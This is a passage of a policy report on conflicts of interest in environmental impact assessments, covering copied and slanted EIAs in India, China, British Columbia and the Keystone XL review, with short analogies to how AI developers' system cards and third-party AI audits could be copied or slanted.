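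Reused wording can also hide a risk even when every number is correct. *Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021) examines how EIAs for 46 large American gas pipelines dealt with landslides. The federal energy regulator publishes these EIAs, with help from consultants. The EIA for the Constitution pipeline describes "several locations" as susceptible to landslides and gives the mileage. The EIA for the Mountain Valley pipeline uses almost the same sentences. Constitution's route crossed no high-risk land, whereas Mountain Valley's crossed more than 200 miles of it, and landslides repeatedly struck Mountain Valley during construction. Someone who read only one of the EIAs could not have known that Mountain Valley was unusual.

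To find such passages, Hileman and colleagues gave each word in a document the weight

tf × ln(N/df)

where tf is how often the word occurs in that document, N is the number of documents and df is how many of them contain the word. Two of the pipelines' EIAs had no relevant landslide text, so N was 44. A word that occurs in all 44 gets a weight of zero, because ln(1) is 0, while each use of a word found in only two counts for ln(22), or about 3.1. The program then compares two documents' lists of weights and scores their similarity from 0 to 1.

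About 7% of the 946 pairs of EIAs were more alike than a statistical model predicted from their location, landslide risk and length. This is weak evidence of widespread copying, because the cut-off was the top of an 86% range and roughly 7% of pairs might land above it by chance. The matching passages are stronger evidence, although Hileman and colleagues stress that recycled text alone does not show that a regulator is shirking. Their method also shows that officials can compare EIAs without spending much time.

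### How harmful effects become insignificant

Assessors usually sort the effects they predict in an EIA into "significant" and "not significant", and officials weigh the significant ones against the project's benefits. The line between significant and not significant is therefore a good place to look for slant.

Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, examined 68 statements from seven places, including Brazil, California, Queensland, and England and Wales. The median number of significant effects per statement was two for the project itself and zero for cumulative effects, which build up with the effects of other projects.

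About a fifth of the statements rated effects both before and after the planned remedies. These statements proposed remedies for 447 significant effects and rated only 22 as still significant once those remedies were counted. Yet Singh and colleagues found that none of the 68 statements assessed both how well the remedies would work and how uncertain that was. Between 5% and 11% of remedies came with wording such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether the company would do anything.

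Small mistakes about how well a remedy works can matter a great deal. If a treatment plant is expected to remove 95% of a pollutant but removes only 80%, four times as much gets through (20% instead of 5%).

An innocent explanation for these numbers is that companies may drop or redesign their worst projects before writing a statement, and that many remedies do work. Singh and colleagues' findings on acid mine drainage, the polluted water that can leak from a mine, are harder to explain away. Researchers have recorded this drainage decades and even centuries after a mine closes. Of nine mining statements that dealt with the problem, only one covered that long a period, and most stopped within four years of closure. The planned treatment might have been good enough at some of these mines, but the assessors had not looked far enough ahead to know.

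Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, reviewed ten assessments from British Columbia. They found that assessors had compared the predicted harm with a threshold for fewer than 10% of the things they were supposed to protect. Whenever the predicted harm exceeded a threshold, the assessors found a reason to call it insignificant, even though a numerical threshold ought to leave less room for judgement. Sometimes they switched to a less strict threshold or argued that the model was uncertain.

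Singh, who worked on both studies, described two of the other arguments to the Canadian news site The Narwhal. An assessor can make damage to a local fish population look minor by comparing it with the whole species in the province. Or the assessor can argue that pollution already exceeds the limit, so a little more makes no difference. Either argument could be reasonable in a particular case, but it is suspicious that assessors always found one that worked.

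Ten assessments is a small sample, and Hegmann (2019) published a critique of the study in the same journal. The larger study does not independently confirm the smaller one, because many of the same researchers worked on both and each included ten recent assessments from British Columbia. Singh and colleagues studied only the documents, so they could not compare the predictions with the harm that followed, and they did not compare statements by who had paid for them. A conflict of interest would fit the pattern, but so would a profession that is too optimistic about remedies.

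### Consultants who describe pressure

Some consultants say the pressure is real. In 2015 a biologist in British Columbia warned that a planned pipeline could badly damage a wetland and would need extensive monitoring. He told The Narwhal that the larger consultancy managing the work refused to submit his report and rewrote it. The provincial assessment office later recommended the monitoring he had suggested, which is some evidence that his version was better.

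The same article reports that in 1980 David Mayhood studied a forest in Jasper National Park after a railway company had diverted a stream into it, destroying ten hectares of trees. He wrote that the area had been devastated. The consultancy that had hired him changed this to "altered" in the final report, which it submitted despite his written protest.

Assessors can also leave out evidence before anyone drafts a finding. As a junior biologist, Alana Westwood worked for a firm that depended on one electricity company. While reviewing research on whether a monitoring technique harmed wildlife, she found about 20 papers. Her boss asked how many reported no harm. There were four, and he told her to use only those. Every sentence in the resulting review could have been true, but readers could not have seen the problem without knowing about the omitted papers.

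Companies can also apply pressure through the fee. In *Deciding over nature*, Williams and Dupuy (2016) describe how mining companies in Guatemala pay consultants once at the start, to cover costs, and again when the report is finished, to cover wages. The companies often delay the second payment or never make it, so a consultant who has already done the work has a strong reason to keep the client happy.

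These accounts are better evidence of how slanting happens than of how often it happens. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist, and Westwood herself said that most of her experiences as a consultant met scientific standards. The practitioners whom Jones and colleagues surveyed were mostly unworried about bias. Their answers may conflict with these accounts less than they seem to, because a consultant who has softened many small phrases over a career may not remember any of them as bias.

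### How common are these failures?

The famous cases don't show how common copied EIAs are, because a handful of exposed reports would be consistent with a few dozen copied ones or with thousands. Ritwick Dutta, the lawyer who helped expose the Ratnagiri copying, told Mint that most of the EIAs his group had looked at were cut-and-paste jobs. But his group challenges faulty EIAs, so it mostly sees suspicious ones. Mint found no independent way to check how many were bad.

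Readers caught most of the known cases because someone had carelessly left in the name of a port, a reservoir or a tree. A consultant who copied the same data but changed the names would probably have escaped notice, at least until someone compared the numbers. Luck also played a part, since few people would have studied the Nauroji Nagar report if the trees had not become a scandal.

The best evidence on how often assessments reuse text comes from the United States. Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, used software to look for reused text in 1,015 environmental impact statements that 22 federal agencies published between 2013 and 2020. Reuse mostly occurred where there was a clear reason for it, or where statements shared authors or consulting firms. The researchers concluded that the agencies were largely not treating the statements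 as a formality. This is reassuring about American agencies but a poor guide to Indian mines, where the company hires the author. The study also measured shared wording, so it cannot show how often assessors slant a report they wrote from scratch.

### The same failures in AI documents

AI developers release models often, and each new system card covers many of the same risks as the last, so some repeated text is harmless. For example, a developer that runs the same hacking test on two models has no reason to describe the test differently.

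The AI equivalent of the Ratnagiri river would be a test result that belongs to a different model. Suppose a developer tests one model's ability to help with biological weapons, then releases a more capable successor and prints the old score in the new system card. The identical scores might reveal the copying, as the identical air data did in Rajasthan. A copied sentence would be harder to catch, because a statement that the developer found no sign of a dangerous ability would read the same whether or not anyone had repeated the test on the new model.

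If a new model differs only slightly from the old one, the developer may reasonably argue that the earlier test result still holds. It should then make that argument openly and say which version it tested and when. A villager in Ratnagiri could have checked the environmental assessment by looking for the spruce trees it described. Outsiders can compare the wording of two system cards, but without those details about the test, they cannot tell whether anyone did the testing.

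A developer could slant a risk assessment much as assessors slant an EIA. It might leave out the tests that went badly, as Westwood's boss left out 16 papers, or replace a threshold that a model was about to cross. Anthropic loosened its threshold for novel weapons, but unlike the assessors in British Columbia, it changed a published rule, so outsiders could see the change and argue about it.

A developer can also rely on a safeguard without checking that it works everywhere. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 risk report, when it overlooked the unfiltered contractor platforms. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic copied or slanted anything, but the mistake resembles the one Singh and colleagues found in environmental statements, whose writers listed remedies and assumed they would work.

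## Licensing and punishing the people who write assessments

The firm that told Alana Westwood to use only the four reassuring papers also sent her to count birds in the wrong season. She had no training for the survey and now knows that her methods could never have worked, according to The Narwhal's *We Spoke to Consultants Forced to Alter Their Work to Benefit Industry*. The bird survey went wrong because she lacked competence, the ability to do the work. She had found and understood the right papers for the literature review, but it went wrong because she lacked independence, the freedom to report what the work shows.

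A licensing body can check competence fairly directly, by looking at degrees, past work and laboratories. It has no good way to test whether someone will stand up to a client. Training did not stop the auditors in the 2010 experiment from favouring an imaginary employer.

### How India accredits consultants

In August 2007 the National Accreditation Board for Education and Training (NABET), part of the Quality Council of India, launched a voluntary accreditation scheme for firms that write environmental impact assessments. India's environment ministry made accreditation compulsory in a memorandum of 2 December 2009, which Mishra (2026) attached to a National Green Tribunal filing in *Sanjaya Kumar Mishra versus State of Odisha & Ors*. The ministry would not consider assessments by unregistered consultants after 30 June 2010. Officials explained that consultants were working in too many sectors,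 sometimes without the necessary expertise, staff or laboratories. These complaints all concern competence, and the memorandum still let a project's proponent choose and pay the consultant.

A firm applies, pays a fee and undergoes an assessment of its experts' qualifications and experience, its arrangements for fieldwork and laboratory tests, its quality management, and its offices. A committee then decides which sectors the firm may work in and for which category of project. Category A projects go to the central government for appraisal, while category B projects usually go to a state authority. The committee approves individual experts in the same way. The firm must correct any faults the assessors find before it gets its certificate. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change later wrote the limits on sector and category into the EIA rules, so a firm approved only for cement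 plants cannot assess a dam.

NABET's assessors return every year. If a firm loses its only approved expert in a field, it must report the departure within a month and get a replacement approved within the next two. Each EIA must open with a declaration signed by the experts who worked on it and by the head of the firm. The first chapter must give the total cost of the study and the cost of the baseline measurements. Readers could infer from a very small sum that there had been little fieldwork. The ministry's terms of reference for a recent cement project also required a plagiarism certificate, presumably because of the copying scandals.

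The scheme is still growing. In *Empanelment of Accreditation Members for the Nuclear Sector under EIA Scheme* (2026), NABET sought people to help it judge consultants for nuclear projects.

NABET also has a conflict of interest, since it collects fees from the consulting firms it evaluates. But those firms cannot easily shop around for a lenient accreditor, the way a mining company can shop around for a lenient consultant.

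### Suspensions and bans

NABET can suspend or cancel a firm's accreditation, or bar the firm, for submitting false information, changing its experts without permission, not paying its fees or failing to report an "evident conflict of interest". That phrase cannot refer to the ordinary arrangement in which the proponent pays, because every firm would then have to report itself on every job. The ministry also treats accreditation and freedom from conflicts of interest as separate matters. Down To Earth's *MoEF&CC issues recommendations to improve environment clearance and monitoring process* reports that in October 2017 the ministry recommended that EIAs come from an accredited consultant with no conflict of interest. The second condition would be unnecessary if accreditation already guaranteed it.

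NABET's committee acts once a court, the tribunal or another official body has confirmed that a firm hid or misrepresented facts in an EIA. It can also consider complaints from the public, after asking for clarification. For fraud, it can disqualify a firm or an individual expert for up to one year. The firm may then reapply, with a promise from its chief executive that a repeat offence will exclude it permanently.

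The bans that Mishra lists in the filing came from the ministry or from Odisha's state authority. In April 2024 the state authority barred P & M Solution, an accredited firm, for six months over false and misleading information about stone quarries. In September 2025 it barred another consultancy for twelve months over misleading studies of how fast rivers replace the sand that miners remove. In March 2022 the ministry barred Ramky Enviro Services, also accredited, from appearing before its expert committee for six months, about 17 months after sending the firm its first notice.

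How well bans like these deter shading depends on how long they last and how likely detection is. In the earlier example of a consultant deciding whether to shade a report, the expected gain was $250,000. Suppose the consultant's firm makes a profit of $1 million a year. A six-month ban would cost it $500,000, so shading pays unless the chance of detection is above 50%. A one-year ban would lower that break-even point to 25%, and a permanent ban that wiped out ten years of profit would lower it to 2.5%. A ban should also cost the firm some later clients, although a few may not mind a consultant known for shading reports in clients' favor.

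### What official audits found

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has repeatedly found that officials did not enforce the accreditation rule. Its *Environmental Clearance and Post Clearance Monitoring* (2016) identified consultants whose accreditation was provisional or incomplete. According to GOI Monitor, five of the seven river valley and hydroelectric projects examined received clearance even though their consultants were not registered.

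A later audit of 43 coastal approvals had no better results, though some of the earlier cases might have happened because the scheme was new. In 21 of the 43, the consultant had no accreditation or none for that sector (BQ Prime's *India's statutory auditor finds lapses in environmental clearance for coastal projects*). In West Bengal, state officials cleared two cement projects based on EIAs that the companies had written themselves (Down To Earth's *West Bengal green assessor failed to perform its duty well*).

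Checking whether a firm is on NABET's public register takes a few minutes, and officials who do not do it are unlikely to notice a doctored air reading. The audits also show very little about whether accreditation works when officials enforce it. Testing that would require comparing the accuracy of accredited and unaccredited firms' assessments, not counting missing certificates. Copied assessments kept appearing after 2010, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the scheme.

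### The 2026 tribunal filing

Mishra, an environmental lawyer, asked the tribunal in 2026 to order an inquiry into three environmental impact assessments by J.M. EnviroNet, an accredited firm. The tribunal may reject Mishra's allegations.

One of the three EIAs is for the expansion of a cement works in Odisha. The ministry's terms of reference required measurements of hydrocarbons in the air. The firm stated in its checklist that it had measured them at eight places and referred readers to a section of the EIA, but that section reports polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a narrower group of chemicals. The extracts attached to the filing support Mishra's claim on this point. Mishra also alleges that the firm modelled dust from the two small generators now at the site, of 1.0 and 1.2 megawatts, when the company already had permission for two of 6 megawatts each. If so, the forecast leaves out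 much of the generating capacity the plant is allowed to use. The firm is also accused of omitting the cost of the study from all three EIAs, despite NABET's rule.

Mishra first complained about one of the other EIAs, for a coal mine, in November 2024. The ministry approved the change to the mine in July 2025 based on the same EIA, and Mishra says the complaints went unanswered.

Whatever the tribunal decides, the case shows that NABET mostly waits for an official body to confirm that an EIA is misleading. The body best placed to do so is often the one that accepted the EIA and granted clearance, so it would have to admit its own mistake. Courts and the tribunal can also confirm it, but only if a member of the public brings a case.

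### China gives up licensing firms

China first addressed a different conflict of interest. Many of its consultancies belonged to the environmental agencies that approved their reports. In 2015, after the Communist Party's anti-corruption inspectors criticised this arrangement, the environment ministry ordered all such consultancies to separate from the agencies by the end of 2016. This removed the officials' stake in the consultancies whose reports they approved. But the consultancies still depended on proponents for their fees, perhaps more than before, because they could no longer rely on a parent agency to bring in customers.

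In December 2018 the national legislature amended the EIA law and abolished the licence for consultancies, though an assessment's lead author still needs a national qualification. A company with enough technical ability may now write its own assessment, as AI developers do, and it is responsible for the contents even if someone else writes them. The amendment also raised the penalties. A consultancy that produces a seriously defective report can be fined three to five times its fee, and the people who wrote it can be banned from such work for five years.

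In November 2019, officials began giving penalty points to firms and individual authors for faults in their reports. Anyone who collects too many in a year may not submit new reports for a time. Since March 2021 the criminal law has explicitly covered people who deliberately falsify an environmental assessment. They face up to five years in prison, or five to ten if the project affects major public safety and the false report leads to exceptionally heavy losses.

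The copied assessment for Shenzhen Bay appeared about four months after the points system began. The threat of points did not prevent the copying, but judging the system on one early case would be unfair, especially as the criminal penalties came later.

The number of firms and authors punished is a poor measure of success, because it could rise when reports get worse or when inspectors work harder. A better test would be to have independent experts mark a random sample of reports from before and after the reforms, with dates and names hidden. Without a test like this, it is hard to say whether abolishing the licence made Chinese assessments better or worse.

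### Company-paid professionals in British Columbia

Under a system called "professional reliance", British Columbia's government depends heavily on biologists, engineers, foresters and others whom companies pay. These professionals usually belong to a body that sets entry standards and can discipline them. In some areas the province went much further than India and let them make the decision as well as write the report.

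When the forestry company Tolko planned to clear-cut land upstream of rancher Randy Saugstad's cattle, ministry staff agreed that the logging would probably affect his water. They told him they couldn't stop it because the law left the final decision to Tolko's own foresters. Saugstad's stream was later wrecked. He sued, and Tolko settled without accepting responsibility. West Coast Environmental Law described his case in The Narwhal during a government review of the system. The same article reports that engineers on a contaminated soil project at Shawnigan Lake had an ownership interest in it, and that neither the government nor the engineers' professional body objected.

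*Who is watching B.C.'s environmental watch dogs?*, in BCBusiness, describes another case where, as at Shawnigan Lake, professional qualifications were not the issue. Canadian rules allowed a registered biologist to vouch that a project would not harm fish, which spared the company a federal review. A consultant whom the magazine calls Braden Robinson said that a supervisor did this for the riskiest phase of a multibillion-dollar energy project, which Robinson thought the government should have reviewed. The client avoided paying to replace lost habitat, and the supervisor strengthened a valuable relationship. The supervisor may honestly have disagreed about the danger to fish, but the project was able to skip the review because of a registration that was supposed to protect the public.

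Robinson's employer fired him some months after he first spoke to the magazine, for reasons it does not give.

Mark Haddock, a lawyer who had previously criticised professional reliance, led the review and made 121 recommendations in 2018. The province passed the Professional Governance Act that November. It put the professional bodies under a government superintendent, required members to report dangerous conduct by colleagues and gave those who did so some protection against reprisals. That protection makes professionals more independent, but companies still choose and pay them. The Act did not adopt West Coast Environmental Law's proposal that the government pick them from an approved list, at random where possible.

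The superintendent can find out whether the professional bodies investigate complaints and discipline their members. Discipline figures cannot show whether biologists now deliver more findings that their clients dislike, which would be more useful to know.

### The case for accreditation

Licences are still useful because incompetent assessors do a lot of damage, and independence would not make them competent. A registered biologist told BCBusiness that her staff had joined another firm's wildlife survey and found its people surveying the wrong site. Another consultant visited land that junior scientists had not marked as sensitive and saw protected ducks and frogs in plain sight. India's rules on approved experts and site visits are meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

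Accreditation also lets the regulator punish a firm for a false report by revoking its license. The firm could then lose the benefit of what it has invested in staff, laboratories and yearly inspections. Without licensing, a consultant who produces a false report can keep finding clients unless someone wins a case in court.

A licence can help an honest assessor resist pressure. When a client asks for a softer finding, it is much easier to say "we would lose our accreditation" than "I don't think that's right". An aquatic ecologist with 18 years' experience in British Columbia told BCBusiness that stronger professional standards, like those for engineers, were the best defence. The threat of losing accreditation should work if clients believe it. Clients in India have little reason to, because the worst penalty for a first fraud is a year's disqualification and officials often accept reports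 from firms with no accreditation.

### Licensing AI auditors

Some lawmakers want governments to license independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess AI developers. India's experience suggests that governments should license each auditor for particular kinds of work. A team that excels at testing whether a model can break into computer networks may know nothing about biological weapons, and a general certificate would not show this. The regulator would also need to retest auditors often, because methods for examining last year's models may not work on this year's.

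Such a licence would address competence. An AI developer could still choose the most agreeable firm on the approved list, and might find that choice easier to defend in public because every listed firm was certified. NABET advertises its logo to consultants as a way to improve their brand image. Governments that also want independence will need separate rules on who selects the auditor, what else the developer pays it for and whether its staff may own shares in the developer.

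Bans are also harder to use in a small market. An Indian regulator can bar a consultancy for six months without much disruption, because proponents have plenty of others to hire. If only three or four firms could audit a frontier developer, barring one might delay several audits, and the regulator would be tempted to issue only a warning. The auditors would also have few possible clients, so losing one would hurt them far more than it hurts a consultancy with many. Barring the individuals responsible, as NABET and the Chinese government can, would punish misconduct without closing a whole firm.

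Above all, the regulator must be able to discover a false audit. It should have the power to open an investigation without waiting for a court or for the agency that accepted the audit. It also needs access to the developer's systems to repeat some of the auditor's tests. An AI audit may rest almost entirely on confidential evidence, so outsiders are unlikely to catch a false one. An auditor who slanted the findings could keep a licence for years, and the licence would make the audit look more trustworthy than it was.

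## Having someone else prepare or review the assessment

Under accreditation, the proponent can still pick the approved consultant it prefers. A government can instead choose the consultant and charge the proponent for the work. It can also let the proponent's consultant write the assessment, then have it reviewed by a permanent body of experts or by any interested scientists and members of the public.

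### When the agency chooses and the proponent pays

For decades, the United States relied on federal agencies to choose who wrote environmental reviews. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major project before approving it. If the effects are likely to be significant, the project needs a full environmental impact statement. If they are smaller or uncertain, a shorter environmental assessment is enough.

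The old rule on who could write an environmental impact statement came from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. Hansen, Wolff and McCold quote it in full in *The Conflict of Interest Problem in EIS Preparation*. The agency had to write the statement itself or choose the contractor who did. The contractor had to declare in a signed disclosure statement that it had "no financial or other interest" in the project's outcome. An official then had to evaluate the work independently and take responsibility for its contents.

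The Council later narrowed its definition of an interest. In 1981 it included any known benefit except a better professional reputation, such as a promise of construction work or a project that would help proposals by the firm's other clients. Some contractors complained that the rule cast unwarranted suspicion on them, and the Council came to think that agencies were excluding qualified firms. In 1983 it advised that a firm could not assess a project while holding a contract to build it, but that a conflict of interest was unlikely if the firm had no separate stake and no guarantee of later work.

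A firm could therefore write the impact statement and win the construction contract afterwards. This was a serious gap, because even the expectation of later work gives a consultant a reason to slant the report. The Department of Energy set a stricter rule for one contract in 1996, barring the winner for five years from any work that stemmed directly from its assessments.

Hansen and colleagues also doubted that disclosure could do much. They argued that everyone has interests, so the rule could at most prevent hidden conflicts. The rule did not apply to the shorter assessments, which applicants could write themselves. By one estimate, agencies were completing about 50,000 of these a year.

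Courts rarely enforced the rule strictly. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Keystone XL Pipeline Project Compliance Follow-up Review* (2014) describes a 1991 case in which the Federal Aviation Administration had not obtained a disclosure statement from a contractor that had a separate contract with the applicant for related work. The court ordered the agency to get the statement but did not throw out the assessment. In such cases, judges asked whether the breach had compromised the "objectivity and integrity" of the process, and were usually satisfied if the agency had supervised the contractor closely.

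### The Keystone XL pipeline

In September 2008 the energy company TransCanada applied to build Keystone XL, a 1,700-mile oil pipeline from the tar sands of Alberta to the Gulf Coast. Because the pipeline would cross the border, the State Department had to decide whether to permit it. The department used the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's method of choosing a contractor, which gave the applicant a large role. TransCanada drafted the request for proposals, sent it to nine companies it had chosen and ranked three of the four that bid. The department chose TransCanada's favourite, Cardno Entrix.

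The New York Times then reported that Cardno Entrix had called TransCanada a "major client" in its marketing, and 14 members of Congress asked for an investigation. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the Keystone XL Pipeline Permit Process* (2012) found no evidence of improper influence. Officials told the inspectors that TransCanada's ranking had not mattered. Their account has some support, because on an earlier pipeline TransCanada had ranked a different firm first and the department had picked Cardno Entrix anyway.

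The inspectors also looked at what Cardno Entrix had earned from TransCanada projects. According to figures the firm supplied, 99.7% of that revenue came from four reviews that federal agencies directed, and the rest came from ordinary corporate work. The inspectors saw no conflict in the four reviews because the government was the client. This distinction is reasonable, since even an imaginary client shifted auditors' judgments in the 2010 experiment. But TransCanada still decided which firms could bid for its next review, so Cardno Entrix had a reason to stay on good terms with it.

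Friends of the Earth (2012) replied that the department had ignored safeguards against conflicts of interest, and the inspectors' own findings support this. Officials had taken Cardno Entrix's conflict statement "at face value" and had not asked TransCanada for the certificate that the Commission's handbook required.

The department was also poorly equipped to supervise a contractor. It had given the job of coordinating the review to a succession of foreign service officers with little or no experience of environmental law. When the US Fish and Wildlife Service needed to discuss endangered species, it initially dealt almost entirely with the contractor.

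The department changed its procedure in May 2012, the same month TransCanada applied again with a new route through Nebraska. Officials invited bids from ten firms, each of which had appeared on more than one list of recommendations from federal agencies and TransCanada. A panel of six officials interviewed the three bidders and chose Environmental Resources Management (ERM). ERM sent its bills to TransCanada but needed the department's permission to discuss anything else with the company.

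The department asked ERM in a questionnaire whether, in the past three years, it had any direct or indirect relationship with a business that the project could affect. ERM answered no, on the much narrower grounds that it had no existing contract or working relationship with TransCanada. ERM's deputy project manager had worked on TransCanada projects as recently as 2011, and two ERM affiliates had worked on an Alaskan pipeline that TransCanada was developing with ExxonMobil. The Christian Science Monitor's *State Department watchdog probes Keystone XL review* also mentions a 2010 document in which ERM listed TransCanada as a client. When the department published the ERM team's résumés, it blacked out their past projects as confidential business information.

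In a 2013 letter to the Inspector General, published by Friends of the Earth, critics pointed out that ERM's clients included Shell, Total and Valero, which had signed up to send oil through the pipeline. ERM also paid dues to the American Petroleum Institute, which was campaigning for the pipeline.

The inspectors reported in February 2014 that the department had largely followed its own guidance and had handled conflicts of interest effectively. They accepted that ERM's answer was incomplete, but found the missing information elsewhere in its submissions. They did not think ERM's work on other pipelines or its membership of a trade association disqualified it. The department had asked ERM to turn down some work on other pipelines while the review continued. However, the department's lawyers had not written down their early analysis of ERM's conflicts, so the inspectors had to reconstruct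 it from interviews.

Congressman Raúl Grijalva replied that following a flawed procedure did not make it less flawed, according to Mother Jones' *State Dept. Investigators* (2014). His objection was fair because the inspectors had tested ERM against a definition of conflict that they themselves called "narrow". Under the Council's 1981 guidance, a benefit to ERM's other clients could have disqualified the firm, and oil companies with space booked on the pipeline come close to that description.

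Supporters of the pipeline read too much into the report as well. Senator John Hoeven treated it as affirming the impact statement's findings in his office's *Hoeven Statement on Today’s Inspector General Report Finding No Conflict of Interest* (2014). But the inspectors had examined how the department chose ERM and had not checked ERM's science. TransCanada, by then renamed TC Energy, abandoned the pipeline in 2021 after President Biden revoked its permit.

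### What American applicants may write in 2026

Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to let project sponsors write more of the documents. The current text, U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), requires every lead agency to have a procedure that allows a sponsor to prepare an environmental assessment or an environmental impact statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must still evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for it.

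In 2020 the Council replaced the declaration of "no financial or other interest" with a duty to disclose any such interest. It then repealed all its regulations, including that duty, effective April 2025, and confirmed the repeal in January 2026. The amended law contains no equivalent, so any duty to disclose a conflict now depends on each agency's own procedures.

Those procedures let applicants write much of their own environmental review. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed that applicants may write full impact statements as well as the shorter assessments the department already accepted from them. The Department of Agriculture goes further and lets applicants prepare the paperwork showing that a project is exempt from both, according to WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures*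 (2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice had objected that Agriculture's rule unlawfully widened the use of documents prepared by applicants and contractors.

Losing the disclosure statement may matter less than it seems, because the old one revealed little about ERM and courts rarely acted on a breach. The more important change is that the agency no longer chooses the author, so an applicant that writes its own impact statement, or hires someone to write it, is in much the same position as an Indian mining company. The main protection left is the agency's independent evaluation, which requires time and expert staff.

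Time and expertise may both be scarce. Agencies now generally have two years to finish an impact statement, and a project's sponsor can go to court if the agency misses the deadline. The first impact statement for Keystone XL took two and a half years. Zakaria reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency lost nearly 700 scientists during President Trump's first term. An agency can borrow expertise, and Interior's rule allows its bureaus to ask another agency to verify an applicant's analysis, but the other agency must have specialists available.

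### Standing bodies of experts

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment is a separate body that assembles a panel of specialists for each report it reviews. The panel judges whether the report is accurate and complete enough to support a decision, but the responsible authority makes the decision. The specialists see the full report and can visit the site, but they rely on the author's measurements rather than doing their own surveys. Serious criticism is hard to ignore quietly because the Commission publishes its advice and an authority that departs from it has to give reasons.

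Zakaria holds up the design of the Dutch system of independent review as a model, but evidence of its effect on decisions is harder to find. In 2012, Arts, Runhaar and colleagues reviewed 25 years of Dutch and British practice and concluded that environmental assessment seemed to be performing quite well in both countries. Britain has no comparable commission, so the comparison gives little reason to credit the Dutch Commission for the result. A better test would compare reports before and after the Commission's advice and check whether the corrections changed what the authorities approved.

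India's expert appraisal committees have more influence over the decision, because they recommend whether to grant clearance. If the ministry disagrees, it must send the case back with its reasons before it can overrule the committee. Members see the full EIA and the public hearing record. They can ask for more data, as they did at Kuraloi, but the proponent supplies it.

Reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. In 2009, in *Utkarsh Mandal v. Union of India*, the Delhi High Court criticised the government for appointing a director of four mining companies to chair the committee that appraised mines. A chairman like this could do more damage than a biased consultant, since he would influence the outcome for every mine the committee appraised. The court also held that the committee had to give reasons for its recommendations.

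The ministry refused fewer than 2% of new mining projects from 2006 to 2008, and a rate that low gives a proponent little reason to fear refusal. It does not prove that the committees approved everything regardless of merit, because companies may have dropped their worst proposals early, and a committee can improve a project by attaching conditions, as the one for Kuraloi did. But a committee that has 20 minutes or less for each project has little chance of finding a problem that the author has not pointed out.

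### Comments from scientists and the public

Outside critics did improve the first Keystone XL assessment. The Environmental Protection Agency rated the April 2010 draft "Inadequate Information", its label for a draft that needs formal revision. Several other federal agencies said it lacked information or analysis. The State Department had to publish a supplementary draft, which added 11 months. In November 2011, after continuing concern about Nebraska's fragile Sand Hills, the department announced that it would study routes that avoided them.

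The Environmental Protection Agency was an unusually strong reviewer. It had the whole draft and its own specialists, and it could refer an unresolved dispute to the White House, but it could not make the State Department accept its views. Two agencies thought the drafts had not shown that the alternative routes were unreasonable, but they acknowledged the department could decide not to study those routes further.

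Scientists who review a report for villagers or a campaign group have far less power. They see only what their client can obtain, which in India may be a summary or a document released months after the approval. They can take their own samples if someone pays and the site is accessible. Officials can often ignore their findings unless a court intervenes. These reviewers can still be very effective when a mistake is obvious, such as the Russian text that E-Law found in the Ratnagiri EIA.

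Members of the public can catch such mistakes only if they see the text in time, as readers in Shenzhen did. American agencies no longer have to show the public a draft. Congress requires them to ask for comments when they announce that they intend to prepare an impact statement, before a draft exists. According to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), Interior's bureaus need not circulate a draft or invite comments after that, although they may, and some recently have. Mondaq's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* describes the same policy at the Department of Agriculture.

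Federal agencies have kept more of their role. Before completing an impact statement, the lead agency must still obtain comments from federal agencies with relevant legal authority or expertise, and those comments must accompany the proposal through the review. An objection like the Environmental Protection Agency's is therefore still possible. But local residents may never see a draft, so they may not have the chance to point out an error such as the wrong river.

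### Can a good reviewer make up for a conflicted author?

Review is attractive because it combines the author's knowledge of the project with the judgment of someone who gains nothing from its approval. A competent reviewer can spot a contradiction about forest land, a forecast that covers too short a period or a remedy unsupported by evidence. Authors who expect such a review may also take more care, and a list of corrected errors would not show that benefit.

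But some faults can't be detected from a report's text. As a made-up example, suppose that an expert reader could detect 60% of the serious faults in a set of reports, and that the reviewers catch half of those. Review then removes 30% of the serious faults, and even perfect reviewers would remove only 60%. Nobody could have learned from Alana Westwood's bird survey how many birds had been there in the right season, whereas a reader of her literature review could have found the missing 16 papers by repeating the search.

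Review might even lower the share of faults that readers can see. If a consultant knows that experts will read the report closely but nobody will visit the site, they can avoid contradictions and adjust the measurements instead.

Reviewers also inherit the author's decisions about what to study. An impact statement begins with the project's purpose, which largely determines which alternatives seem reasonable. If a pipeline's purpose is to carry oil between two places, the alternatives will probably be other routes, but if it is to meet demand for fuel, they might include not building a pipeline at all. Interior's handbook tells officials to consider the applicant's goals when they define the purpose. Some commenters feared that this would rule out good alternatives, and the department replied that officials need not adopt those goals as their own. Independent reviewers can help most if they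 comment on the scope before the author begins. Widening it after the report is finished causes delay, so everyone involved will be under pressure to accept the existing scope.

Asking for more evidence is a weak remedy if the author gathers it. It works much better if the reviewer can take some measurements or hire someone independent of the proponent. When American agencies decide how thorough an assessment a project needs, the law requires them to commission new research only if it is essential to a choice between alternatives and reasonable in cost and time. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, the procedures that agencies adopted in 2025 generally bar them from conducting new research to complete their reviews. An agency could then be fully responsible for an applicant's impact statement but unable to test its data.

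If an AI developer chose the tests and supplied the results, outside reviewers of its safety case can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether another test would have gone badly. To find that out, they would need to run some tests themselves, as backcheckers in Gujarat did when they returned to factories to repeat auditors' pollution readings.

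## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

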